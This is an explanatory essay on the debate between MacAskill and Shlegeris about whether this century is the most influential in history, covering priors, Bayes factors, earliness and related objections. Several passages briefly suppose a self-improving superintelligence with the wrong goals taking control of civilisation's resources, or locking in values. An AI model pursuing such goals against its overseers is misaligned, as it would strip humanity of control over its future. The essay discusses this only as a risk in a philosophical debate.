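# Buck Shlegeris's reply to Will MacAskill on whether this is the most influential century

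## MacAskill's case that our time is probably not the most influential

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. It matters mainly to longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal. Longtermists who believe the hypothesis have a reason to spend money and working years now, for instance on lowering the risk of human extinction this century. Those who expect a later time to be more influential have a reason to save money or recruit like-minded people to act later.

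The philosopher William MacAskill thinks our time is probably not the most influential in history, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks MacAskill's main argument is flawed. Both come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. MacAskill now works at the research group Forethought, which lists him as a cofounder of several of the movement's organisations and a former associate professor at Oxford. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research and previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MacAskill made his case in September 2019 in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. Fourteen months later, in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Shlegeris (2020) granted that the evidence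 for our time being the most influential would be too weak if MacAskill's starting probability were right, but disputed that probability.

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous period after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. That working paper grew out of the forum post and became a book chapter in 2022.

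### What "influential" means

MacAskill defines the most influential time in a way that bears on the choice between spending and waiting. It is the time you would choose if you could give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at any time, who must spend it directly rather than invest it. The working paper uses "influentialness" to mean how much expected good a unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly.

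How influential a time is, in MacAskill's sense, depends on how pivotal it is and how well people living then know what to do about it. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole future of the human race and no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but had very little influence in this sense, because nobody in that position could have turned resources into expected good. We could be in a similar position. Perhaps this century is a turning point, but we understand it so poorly that our money would do more good in the hands of better-informed people later on. MacAskill would then say that our time is not exceptionally influential, which would surprise many people who talk about "the most important century."

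The definition also concerns what one altruist can do rather than how much happens overall. The twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have been able to achieve more in the seventeenth, which had about a fifth as many people.

### Two views on which the hinge is now

MacAskill knows of two broad pictures of history that would make the hypothesis true, or something close to it.

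On the Time of Perils view, named by the astronomer Carl Sagan, extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if we get through this period. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and synthetic biology may soon let people create pathogens that could kill everyone. Proponents expect that within a few centuries we will either become wise enough to handle our technology or spread to other planets and become harder to wipe out. The view depends on this fall in risk. If risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if it rises further, some later century matters most. MacAskill adds that people must also be able to do an unusual amount to reduce the risk, because a danger that nobody could lessen would give altruists nothing to do.

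On the Value Lock-In view, a coming technology will let the people alive at the time fix the values that govern the rest of the future. In the best-known version, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that technology is artificial intelligence. Someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the AI is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its goals then determine what happens to every resource that civilisation could ever reach, unless its builders have managed to control it, in which case the preferences of whoever controls it do, whether that is everyone or a small group. MacAskill credits Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering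 or advanced brainwashing.

The first view also involves AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the total existential risk this century (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value) is about one in six. He attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

### The base-rates argument

MacAskill called his main argument against the hypothesis the "outside-view argument" in 2019 and the "base-rates argument" afterwards. He first claims that the hypothesis has a very low prior, meaning its probability before considering particular evidence. He then argues that the hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable, and finally that the evidence for it is too weak to make up for this.

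For the prior, MacAskill took a trillion years as a rough end point, around when the last stars will form naturally, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, and 0.01% of that is a million, so the expected number of centuries is at least a million. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in 1 million chance. MacAskill thought this too low in one respect, because later centuries have fewer people coming after them, which makes the last century much less likely to be the most influential than the first. But even if the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of history, the prior is still only 1 in 100,000. He called the estimate very rough and said he did not know the right prior.

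A low prior alone does little to settle whether a claim is true. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about 1 in 10^68, yet you are right to believe that you dealt it. If the cards instead come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, you should doubt that anyone shuffled the pack, even though a shuffle is just as likely to produce that sequence as the first one. Perfect order is quite likely from an unshuffled pack and a 1 in 10^68 event from a shuffled one. So even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at one in a million, it would now be roughly sixty orders of magnitude more probable than a shuffled one. The random-looking sequence has no such rival explanation. A claim is fishy, in MacAskill's sense, when some alternative that is not wildly improbable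 would make the same evidence reasonably likely.

The alternative to accepting the hinge hypothesis is that we are reasoning badly. MacAskill also mentions a stranger alternative, that we live in a computer simulation of an interesting period. We would have no particular reason to distrust reasoning that ranked our century the 1,047th most influential, but biased people would tend to rank their own century first. What happens around us is more vivid than the distant past or future, and those who want more work on extinction risk stand to gain if others believe the risk is high. People have also sounded false alarms about new technology, including trains and bicycles. As an older example of the same tendency, the chapter cites the Qin philosopher Li Si, who more than two thousand years ago urged the unification of China as "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill says he dislikes dismissing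 arguments by pointing to biases, but he takes these biases as a reason to be cautious about moving far from the prior.

The last step compares the evidence we have with the evidence we would need. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it multiplies the prior odds. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 moves the odds from 1:99,999 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000. MacAskill rounds this to 10,000. A randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a Bayes factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 100 conventionally counts as "decisive". The arguments for both views are informal and concern future events. MacAskill thought in 2019 that they generally did not rest on extrapolated trends or well-understood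 mechanisms, and that few outside critics had examined them in depth. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than one well-run trial, let alone 3,000 times as much.

MacAskill reached a similar result by estimating the two probabilities directly. He put the chance of seeing apparent signs that we are at the hinge at about 1 if we are, and at 0.01 if we are not. The second estimate would be reasonable if only one of the past hundred centuries had looked like the hinge to people living in it, but he thought the true number was higher, given the births of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. Dividing 1 by 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000.

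The 0.01 figure comes from treating anything that would have impressed people in the year 30 or 1520 as the same kind of evidence as ours. Someone who thinks no earlier century had evidence comparable to today's about AI or engineered pathogens would choose a much lower figure, and the Bayes factor would rise in proportion.

MacAskill has since softened this position. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he cofounded, he said that detailed reasoning about how particular developments work had predicted events better than assuming that broad trends would continue, and gave Covid, solar power and AI as examples. He also cited well-documented trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which is roughly the kind of evidence he had found missing in 2019. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists mechanisms for value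 lock-in among the grand challenges that rapid AI progress would bring.

### Later versions of the prior

In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction to the post, saying that he had stated the prior wrongly, because one divided by the expected number of centuries is not the chance that ours is the most influential. Suppose that civilisation has a 99.99% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion. The expected number is about a million. But civilisation will almost certainly last only 1,000 centuries, so the chance that ours is the most influential is close to 1 in 1,000.

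Under the corrected prior, if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n, so the overall probability depends on how long one expects civilisation to last. MacAskill avoids having to settle that by addressing the joint claim that this is the most influential century and that we have an enormous future ahead of us. He argues that anyone who holds the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In view should find the joint claim fairly likely, since on those views acting wisely this century would probably secure such a future. The prior is still very low, at 1 in ten billion for a history of ten billion centuries.

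The 1/n comes from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that, before looking at your circumstances, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives in a given possible world. Your prior for being among the m most influential of n people is therefore m/n. MacAskill compares this to the chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland, which is 100 in 5.4 million. He considered and rejected an alternative prior from Ord that favours early people.

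In the working paper and chapter, MacAskill applies the rule to people instead of centuries, because a poor farmer today may have no access to the opportunities that make the present influential for others. The claim becomes that we are among the "very most influential" people ever, which he suggests reading as the top million. The Earth should stay habitable for around a billion years, which at a billion people per century makes 10,000 trillion people. If their descendants settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be a trillion trillion people, and the prior for being in the top million would be 1 in a million trillion. MacAskill likens this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. When he turns to the evidence, he uses a far milder assumption of a hundred trillion people, which gives a prior of 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor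 of about 10 million.

A footnote in the chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, which are one ninth for a posterior of 1 in 10. MacAskill's figure of 10 million is right under the standard definition.

MacAskill answers the objection that it hardly matters whether our time is the most influential or just enormously influential. He says much the same argument applies to the weaker claim, because our time is only ten times likelier in advance to be in the top ten than to be first. He also notes that people who accept the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story can't make only the weaker claim, because in that story the arrival of superintelligence is the decisive moment for all of civilisation.

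### Where MacAskill ended up

Despite the tiny priors, MacAskill's posterior in 2019 (the probability he gave the hypothesis after weighing the evidence) was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". He raised it above the prior because of general facts about the present, including that we are early in history, that we all live on one planet and that the economy is growing unusually fast. Starting from 1 in 100,000, a posterior in that range implies a Bayes factor of between 100 and 1,000. MacAskill therefore treated some fairly informal considerations as decisive evidence or better, which is in tension with his doubts about the informal arguments concerning AI and extinction. His estimate was still far below that of many longtermists he knew, who he thought would say more than 30%. He also had a separate argument, based on the growth of knowledge, for expecting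 later people to be more influential.

MacAskill found it plausible that even at a probability of 0.1%, longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true, because so much value lies in the long-run future. He therefore did not see the low probability as a reason to abandon work on existential risk. The probability matters more for how longtermists should divide their money and effort between reducing near-term existential risk and building up resources for later.

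## Shlegeris's reply: the surprising thing is being early

Shlegeris disputes only MacAskill's prior, so he doesn't try to show that evidence about AI could overcome odds of 1 in 100,000 or worse. He agrees that if the prior is that low, the hypothesis is fishy and the evidence for it is too weak. He mentions superintelligence only in passing.

Shlegeris acknowledges that several commenters on MacAskill's 2019 post had already made similar criticisms, and he credits Claire Zabel, Damon Binder and Carl Shulman with suggesting some of his main arguments. He wanted to state the objections more clearly and get more people to discuss them. He concludes that MacAskill's reasoning mostly gives us reason to doubt that we are "early humans", meaning people who live on Earth before humanity spreads through space and flourishes for a very long time. He thinks it gives us little reason to doubt that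 early humans have enormous influence.

### The extinction objection

A century could be pivotal because humanity goes extinct in it. If we should expect our century to be ordinary, Shlegeris argues, we should expect its extinction risk to be ordinary too. MacAskill's original estimate gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries. If every century carries the same risk p, then

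(1 − p)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

and p is about 9.2 divided by ten billion, or roughly 9 in 10 billion. MacAskill had said elsewhere that he put existential risk over the next century below 1%. That is consistent with 9 in 10 billion, but Shlegeris doubted that he meant anything so small and guessed that his real estimate was nearer 0.1%.

Letting the risk vary between centuries doesn't help much. Suppose one century in a million is dangerous and the rest are perfectly safe. Ten billion centuries would then include 10,000 dangerous ones, and for civilisation to have a 0.01% chance of surviving them all, each can carry a risk of at most about 0.09%. Shlegeris gives the limit as 0.07%, which would be right for a 0.1% chance of survival, but his point holds with either figure. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's 0.01% and puts this century's risk at 0.1% has to believe that this century is among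 the riskiest one in a million. Shlegeris, who credits this argument to Greg Lewis, asked why the evidence should be strong enough to support that belief but not a more extreme one. MacAskill found the question odd, since evidence can be strong enough for one claim but too weak for a more extreme one.

Shlegeris argues that we should start from today's risks, because we know more about them than about humanity's chances of lasting a trillion years. He suggests that nuclear weapons alone might carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. If later centuries are about as dangerous, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries and practically no chance of lasting ten billion. So if we believe that all centuries are alike, we should expect a short future. MacAskill's original argument instead started from a small chance of a very long future, which implies that today's risk is close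 to zero.

This objection attacked figures that MacAskill had already withdrawn. He had dropped the assumed chance of lasting a trillion years in a correction in March 2020, eight months before Shlegeris published. Shlegeris quoted the corrected wording in his post but misunderstood it. In the comments, he asked MacAskill to mark the argument as a mistake. MacAskill agreed, then noticed that he had already done so. Shlegeris apologised and added a note to his post saying that the objection no longer applied, though he stood by the others.

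MacAskill also explained that the corrected argument implies nothing about how high extinction risk is this century, because the risk could be high even if we can't reduce it, or if many later centuries face a similar risk.

### Why being early is the surprising part

Shlegeris's main argument, which doesn't depend on the withdrawn figures, is that this century is already exceptional, whether or not it is influential, because it comes so early in a long history. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and about a tenth of them are alive today. So being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

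Suppose that a trillion trillion people will ever live, one of the figures in MacAskill's chapter. A person drawn at random has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance of being among the ten billion or so who live in the most influential century. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we live in the most influential century should demand almost as much evidence that we live this early. But most of us believe that we live early in human history without demanding such evidence, and once we accept that, we have accepted most of the improbability MacAskill objects to.

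That last step also requires that the most influential century be fairly likely to come early, which Shlegeris argues for separately. The two chances differ by a factor of ten wherever that century falls, but if it is equally likely to fall anywhere in history, learning that we are early does nothing to make it likely that we are in it.

Shlegeris thinks that if we insist we are probably not exceptional, we should conclude that we are almost certainly not early humans. That could be because humanity has no long future, we live in a simulation, or we are very confused about our situation, for example because we are dreaming or insane.

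The first possibility is the conclusion of the doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. If you are a random draw from all of them, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 in the smaller world and 1 in 2,000 in the larger one. Being among them is 1,000 times as likely in the smaller world, so finding that you are should lower your probability for the larger world from 50% to about 0.1%.

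Shlegeris notes that this argument is persuasive only under some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Many philosophers combine the self-sampling assumption with the self-indication assumption, which raises your confidence in a world in proportion to the number of people in it. In this example, it makes you start out 1,000 times more confident in the larger world, which exactly cancels the effect of learning that you are early. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and agrees that it neutralises the doomsday argument, but says it leaves open whether we are among the most influential people.

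Shlegeris refers readers to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen for details. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) examines a doomsday argument that starts from our apparent importance instead of our early position. On this argument, it is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever exist, yet we seem to live at a crucial point in history, so we should become more confident that humanity will end soon. Mogensen maintains that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, but that we can resist its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect humanity's long-run future. According to Harris's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, either extinction is very likely or we cannot make a difference to extinction risk.

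MacAskill mostly resists the conclusion by objecting that Shlegeris put almost all the weight on our having a short future, when we could fail to be influential in many other ways. We might know too little, have misguided values, or lack good opportunities. These are reasonable explanations of why we might have less influence than we think, but none of them makes it less surprising that we are early, which is what Shlegeris says needs explaining.

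### The two uses of the simulation argument

In his simulation argument, Nick Bostrom says that a civilisation with enough computing power could run detailed simulations of its ancestors. If such civilisations exist and run many simulations, most people who seem to live in the early twenty-first century are simulated. Suppose that each real twenty-first century has 1,000 simulated copies. Someone who can't tell whether their century is real should then put the chance that it is at about 1 in 1,000. This conclusion doesn't follow if no civilisation ever becomes able to run the simulations, or if every civilisation that could run them chooses not to. Shlegeris thinks it relatively implausible that a vast future would contain no simulations of early intelligent life.

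MacAskill had used the same idea against the hinge hypothesis. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he argued that our descendants would especially want to simulate the most influential period, just as historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. So if you seem to be living in that period, you should suspect more strongly that you are in a simulation. If you are, you have much less reason to work on extinction risk, because a simulated world is likely to have a short future anyway, and if you do prolong it, the simulators may run one fewer simulation afterwards. MacAskill concluded that we shouldn't move far towards believing that we are both at the hinge of history and outside a simulation. But he was reluctant to put much weight on simulations himself, and preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that the arguments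 for the hinge hypothesis are weak.

Shlegeris accepts that the simulation argument makes trying to influence the far future less attractive, but he disagrees with MacAskill about why. In his view, the argument lowers the probability that we are early humans without changing how much influence early humans have. Someone persuaded by it should conclude that they are probably simulated, not that the real people of the twenty-first century had little effect on the future.

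Even the practical effect may be small. In the comments, Shulman suggested choosing a policy for everyone who seems to be in our position, real or simulated, and adding up the consequences. A larger future allows more simulations, which makes it less likely that we are real, but it also gives the real early humans more to influence. These effects largely cancel as long as the real people in our position have much more total influence than the simulated ones.

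### Why early times might be the most influential

Shlegeris asks us to judge whether early times are likely to be influential as if we didn't know we were living in an early time. An outsider told only that a civilisation lasts for billions of years might well guess that its fate was settled near the beginning. Shlegeris gives three reasons to support this.

- Humanity once consisted of very few people, and something like a volcanic eruption could have killed them all.
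- If humanity spreads through the universe, most of civilisation will end up in places that can never again interact with Earth, so no single disaster could destroy everything.
- Technology first gives people the means to destroy the world and might later give them the means to make extinction almost impossible. Civilisations that acquire the protective technology before the dangerous kind kills them could then last for a very long time.

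He discusses only existential risk, but thinks the same analysis applies to other kinds of influence. He treats an event that makes the world permanently less valuable as equivalent to an existential catastrophe. Missing a chance to make the world permanently better can also count as one.

Shlegeris linked to the theory that the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, nearly wiped out humanity about 74,000 years ago. MacAskill agreed that natural disasters threatened us more in the past, but pointed out that recent research casts doubt on this theory. Quoting Ord's *The Precipice*, he noted that the archaeological, genetic and climate evidence may be too imprecise to settle the matter. The low genetic diversity that suggested a population crash could also have come from small groups founding new populations as humans spread out.

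Shlegeris can drop the Toba example without weakening his argument much, because early humans were few and vulnerable in any case. But people who couldn't have prevented an eruption, or known what was at stake, had very little influence in MacAskill's sense, however close they came to extinction. Shlegeris's point about technology avoids this problem, since people who can build dangerous technology have some chance of controlling it.

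### Thorstad's doubts about a permanent fall in risk

For most of civilisation to live in safety, extinction risk has to fall to almost nothing and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether it will. He is arguing against people who think existential risk is very high today and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable, not replying to Shlegeris.

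Thorstad begins with a model, due to Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, so the reduction is worth f × v whatever r is. Even eliminating this century's risk completely would be worth only v, the value of one extra century.

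Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is brief. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century ever afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text says 160, but its table and formula give that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend if a long life follows, but if the same daily risk lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did.

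Thorstad then considers reasons to expect risk to fall, including two that Shlegeris relies on. He agrees that living on several planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. An engineered pathogen or a hostile superintelligence that had killed everyone on Earth could probably kill a few colonists on Mars too. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but only after many millennia. MacAskill makes a similar point in his chapter, adding that we may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

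Protective technology also has problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until existential risk falls towards zero. But the risk in his model comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Some safety technology is dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Countries also have an incentive to leave global safety to other countries.

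Thorstad leaves out one way the danger might end. Advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to address in one paper. The omission is important here because such an AI would be an example of the protective technology Shlegeris has in mind.

In a comment on the EA Forum, Thorstad makes a point about priors that resembles MacAskill's. Few quantities in nature rise for a while, then drop almost to zero and stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect existential risk to do so, he would put the probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion. He also finds it easier to imagine risk falling for a while and then rising again, as people invent new weapons and put reckless leaders in charge of them.

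How surprising a fall in risk would be depends on the alternatives. A constant risk of 20% per century is incompatible with our species having survived for around 3,000 centuries. So anyone who thinks today's risk is that high already believes it rose sharply recently, and the remaining disagreement is about whether it will fall again.

Thorstad's challenge also weakens Shlegeris's argument less than the arguments it targets. Shlegeris claims that *if* humanity has an extremely long future, extinction risk must fall close to zero, which follows from arithmetic. Someone who finds that fall implausible should conclude that the future is probably short, and Shlegeris already lists a short future as one way we could fail to be early humans.

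### Ngo's restatement

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had helped Shlegeris with the post, agreed with its core claims but found its structure hard to follow. He restated the argument in a comment. MacAskill assumes that a long future is possible, since longtermists care most about that case, and he treats every time as equally likely to be the most influential. Ngo gives two reasons to reject that uniform prior.

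Shlegeris makes two points. The first is that it is more reasonable to expect early times to be influential, because humanity will probably expand and because of how technology develops. The second defends part of the extinction objection. If humanity is to survive for a very long time, existential risk must be close to zero in almost every century. For even odds of lasting ten billion centuries, the average risk per century has to be about 7 in 100 billion. A century with a risk of 0.1% would be around 14 million times more dangerous than that. So if we see any substantial risk today that people could prevent, we have very strong evidence that our century is an extreme outlier and extremely influential.

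Ngo says that if we use a uniform prior, we have to believe either that today's risk is incredibly low or that we are in a situation that is almost impossible under that prior. He prefers a prior that gives a higher probability to early times being unusual. He thinks that anyone who assumes a long future should be somewhat more doubtful of the evidence for high risk today, but that MacAskill's prior requires extreme doubt.

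Shlegeris replied that he agreed with all of this. He had also asked whether MacAskill's argument forced him to believe that existential risk is almost zero or that humanity almost certainly has no long future. MacAskill answered that his prior also allowed other possibilities: risk might be higher now but harder to prevent than it will be later, future people might be able to affect equally enormous amounts of value in other ways, or most value might not lie in the future. But he agreed that our position in time justified a very large update away from that prior.

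## How much being early should change the probability

MacAskill also thinks being early matters a great deal, and he objected to Shlegeris's suggestion that he treats early times as no more likely to be influential than later ones. He sets his prior as if he didn't know when he lives, then raises his estimate dramatically, partly because he seems to live very early. But he doesn't think he should raise it far enough to conclude that longtermists should spend their money this century instead of next. He added that nobody had yet given him a quantitative argument for raising it that far.

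MacAskill explained why he keeps earliness out of the prior in the comment *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*. The self-sampling assumption applies the same rule to every property, so a prior that favours early people would have to treat influence differently from properties such as strength. He would also rather count the reasons for favouring early people as evidence, because they are facts about how the world works. And we could be early without being influential, for example if we can't yet reduce extinction risk or if longtermism is false.

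MacAskill also doubted that earlier is always better, since hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers would then have had even more influence than we do. He thinks selling a bag of oats today and spending the money would do more good than giving the oats to an altruist in one of those periods, unless faster economic growth matters far more than most effective altruists believe. Another commenter was unsure, because a bag that sells for about £6 now was worth much more to a medieval farmer, who might also have been the first person to argue for animal welfare.

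Even if MacAskill is right that medieval oat farmers had little influence, this does little to weaken Shlegeris's argument, which compares people living before humanity spreads through space with people living afterwards. It would mean that we and our near successors have a larger share of whatever influence early people have.

### The astronomical numbers cancel

A commenter named Lukas showed that it makes no difference whether we build earliness into the prior or update on it afterwards. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live. Let H be the 10 billion most influential of them and E the 100 billion earliest. For a person drawn at random,

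P(H) = 10^10 / 10^100 = 10^−90

P(E) = 10^11 / 10^100 = 10^−89

Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that an early person is among the most influential:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(E given H) / 10

The size of the future no longer appears in the calculation, which leaves P(E given H), the chance that one of the most influential people is also one of the earliest. MacAskill called Lukas's comment "very clear and exactly right".

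The answer now depends on a quantity that people can reasonably disagree about. The table shows, for several values of that quantity, the chance that an early person is among the most influential and the Bayes factor needed from further evidence to raise that chance to 10%.

| P(E given H) | P(H given E) | Further Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | none |
| 50% | 5% | 2.1 |
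| 10% | 1% | 11 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 111 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 million |

In his chapter, MacAskill asked for a Bayes factor of 10 million. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the most influential people come early needs a factor of only about 100. If MacAskill's posterior of 0.1% to 1% rested on earliness alone, it would put that chance, P(E given H), between 1% and 10%.

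Lukas didn't find P(E given H) any easier to guess than P(H given E). MacAskill thought it helped to estimate P(E given H) separately, because there are considerations on both sides. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round, and if one generation locks in its values, everyone afterwards loses influence. But knowledge accumulates, which favours later people.

A high value of P(E given H) also doesn't guarantee that our century is the influential one. In the 2019 discussion, one commenter initially put the chance that the most influential moment was in the past at 20%, and the chance that it would come in the next ten centuries at 1%. After allowing for the direction of causation, the commenter raised these to more than 50% and 2%. The revised estimates strongly favor early times, but they give each of the next ten centuries only about 0.2% on average.

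The probability also depends on whether the question is about people or centuries. Damon Binder supposed a 10% chance that the single most influential person lives while most of humanity is still on Earth, and that 100 billion people live in that period. Each of them then has a 1 in a trillion chance of being that person. Shulman replied that the question is which century offers the most influence per person, and that about one in thirteen of the people born so far is alive today. Binder's 10% then gives this century a probability of roughly 0.8%, and Shulman thought the 10% was too low.

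### Ord's prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord had already proposed a prior under which the chance of a decisive event falls over time. He meant events such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, which can happen only once.

Suppose such an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and you initially consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n periods without the event, Laplace's law of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it happens in the next one. Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2n + 2).

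Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under Ord's variant. Ord preferred counting people to counting centuries. He estimated that a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to about 1 in 20 and 1 in 40. Another commenter calculated that counting years lived would raise them further, to about 1 in 7 and 1 in 14.

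MacAskill replied that Ord was assigning a prior to a different claim. Ord's figures give the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill was asking whether we are among the most influential people ever. He then raised three problems with using Laplace's rule for the question about influence.

- The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people would follow.
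- The result depends on when we start counting. We could begin with the information age, the industrial revolution, the first civilisations, *Homo sapiens* or the first mammals.
- The probabilities don't add up to 1. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/2 × 1/3 and 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 of being the most influential. The total is 3/4, although one of them must be.

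Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives such as "strongest person" when the total population is known. He would use it when the population is radically uncertain, or when an event at one time rules out the same event later. This also deals with the three-person case, because a lock-in may never happen, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. He also pointed out that the start date matters much less when we count people, because the population was so small for most of prehistory.

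He also thought MacAskill's method proved too much, because it implied almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century. MacAskill's 2020 correction removes the problem for extinction by restricting the argument to histories that last a very long time.

The most serious problem for Ord's prior, which he conceded, is that Laplace's rule applied century by century gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. Ord said this reflected poorly on the prior without quite ruling it out. Another commenter suggested that 2,000 centuries without such an event should move us towards priors on which these events are very rare, and Ord agreed that this might reduce or eliminate the effect he was relying on.

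His more modest claim still holds. The prior only has to give early times a reasonable share of the probability, and it doesn't have to follow Laplace's rule exactly. Lukas suggested a mixture with 30% on a uniform prior, 40% on priors that decline exponentially at various rates, and 30% on other shapes. Suppose the declining priors give a 50% chance that the most influential people come early, and the other priors give almost no chance. Then P(E given H) is 20%, and an early person has a 2% chance of being among the most influential.

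MacAskill strongly agreed that a mixture makes early influence much less surprising. But he updated less than Ord did, partly because he thought Ord's prior gave early people too much weight. He also wanted to count the experiences of all conscious beings, including animals, which makes us less early than if we count only humans.

### Lewis's objection to the size of the update

Greg Lewis thought that MacAskill's numbers were inconsistent. The chapter uses a prior of 1 in 100 million for being among the million most influential people, and suggests that the informal arguments about AI and extinction supply a Bayes factor below 100. Lewis concluded that this reasoning gives a posterior of 1 in a million at most. But MacAskill confirmed in the comments that his posterior was around 0.1%, which requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000. Lewis noted that the claims about people and about centuries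 may deserve different priors, but thought that the chapter would then be confusing. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum post about the chapter, makes the related complaint that MacAskill gives hardly any figures for his own prior and posterior.

Lewis asked why, if informal considerations can supply a factor of 100,000, we should be confident that informal arguments about a particular danger can't supply the rest. He also called MacAskill's argument a bait and switch. People who worry about AI already know that we live early and on one planet. MacAskill, he said, leaves this knowledge out, which makes the prior astronomically low, and then says that the arguments about AI are too weak to overcome it. Lewis worried that people could have used the same reasoning to all but rule out extinction from nuclear winter before anyone had studied the climate.

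MacAskill answered that the large update came from our being early, living on a single planet and growing so fast, and that he had discussed these points in the chapter. He made some small changes to the chapter but thought "bait and switch" was not entirely fair. People have to notice how improbable our position is, he argued, before they can see it as a reason to suspect a simulation. He agreed with Lewis that base rates should be one reason to lower our overall estimate, rather than the framework for the whole discussion.

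MacAskill can also defend the factor of 100,000, because a rare observation can produce a very large Bayes factor without a powerful argument. In Lukas's example, if we roughly guess that P(E given H) is 1%, finding that we are early has a Bayes factor of 10^87. But this defence doesn't help him against the arguments about AI. Once our earliness and the other general facts have brought the probability to 0.1%, those arguments need to supply a factor of about 100 rather than 10 million.

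Shlegeris asked how much of MacAskill's 0.1% came from cases in which his argument was right. Suppose you are 80% confident in a model that gives the hypothesis a 1 in 100 million chance, and the alternatives give it a 0.5% chance on average. Your overall probability is 0.1%, and almost all of it comes from the alternatives. It then hardly matters how far the evidence moves the first model's estimate. This is a fair criticism of the model before it is updated for earliness, but MacAskill's full view includes that update.

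### Shulman on what the update leaves unchanged

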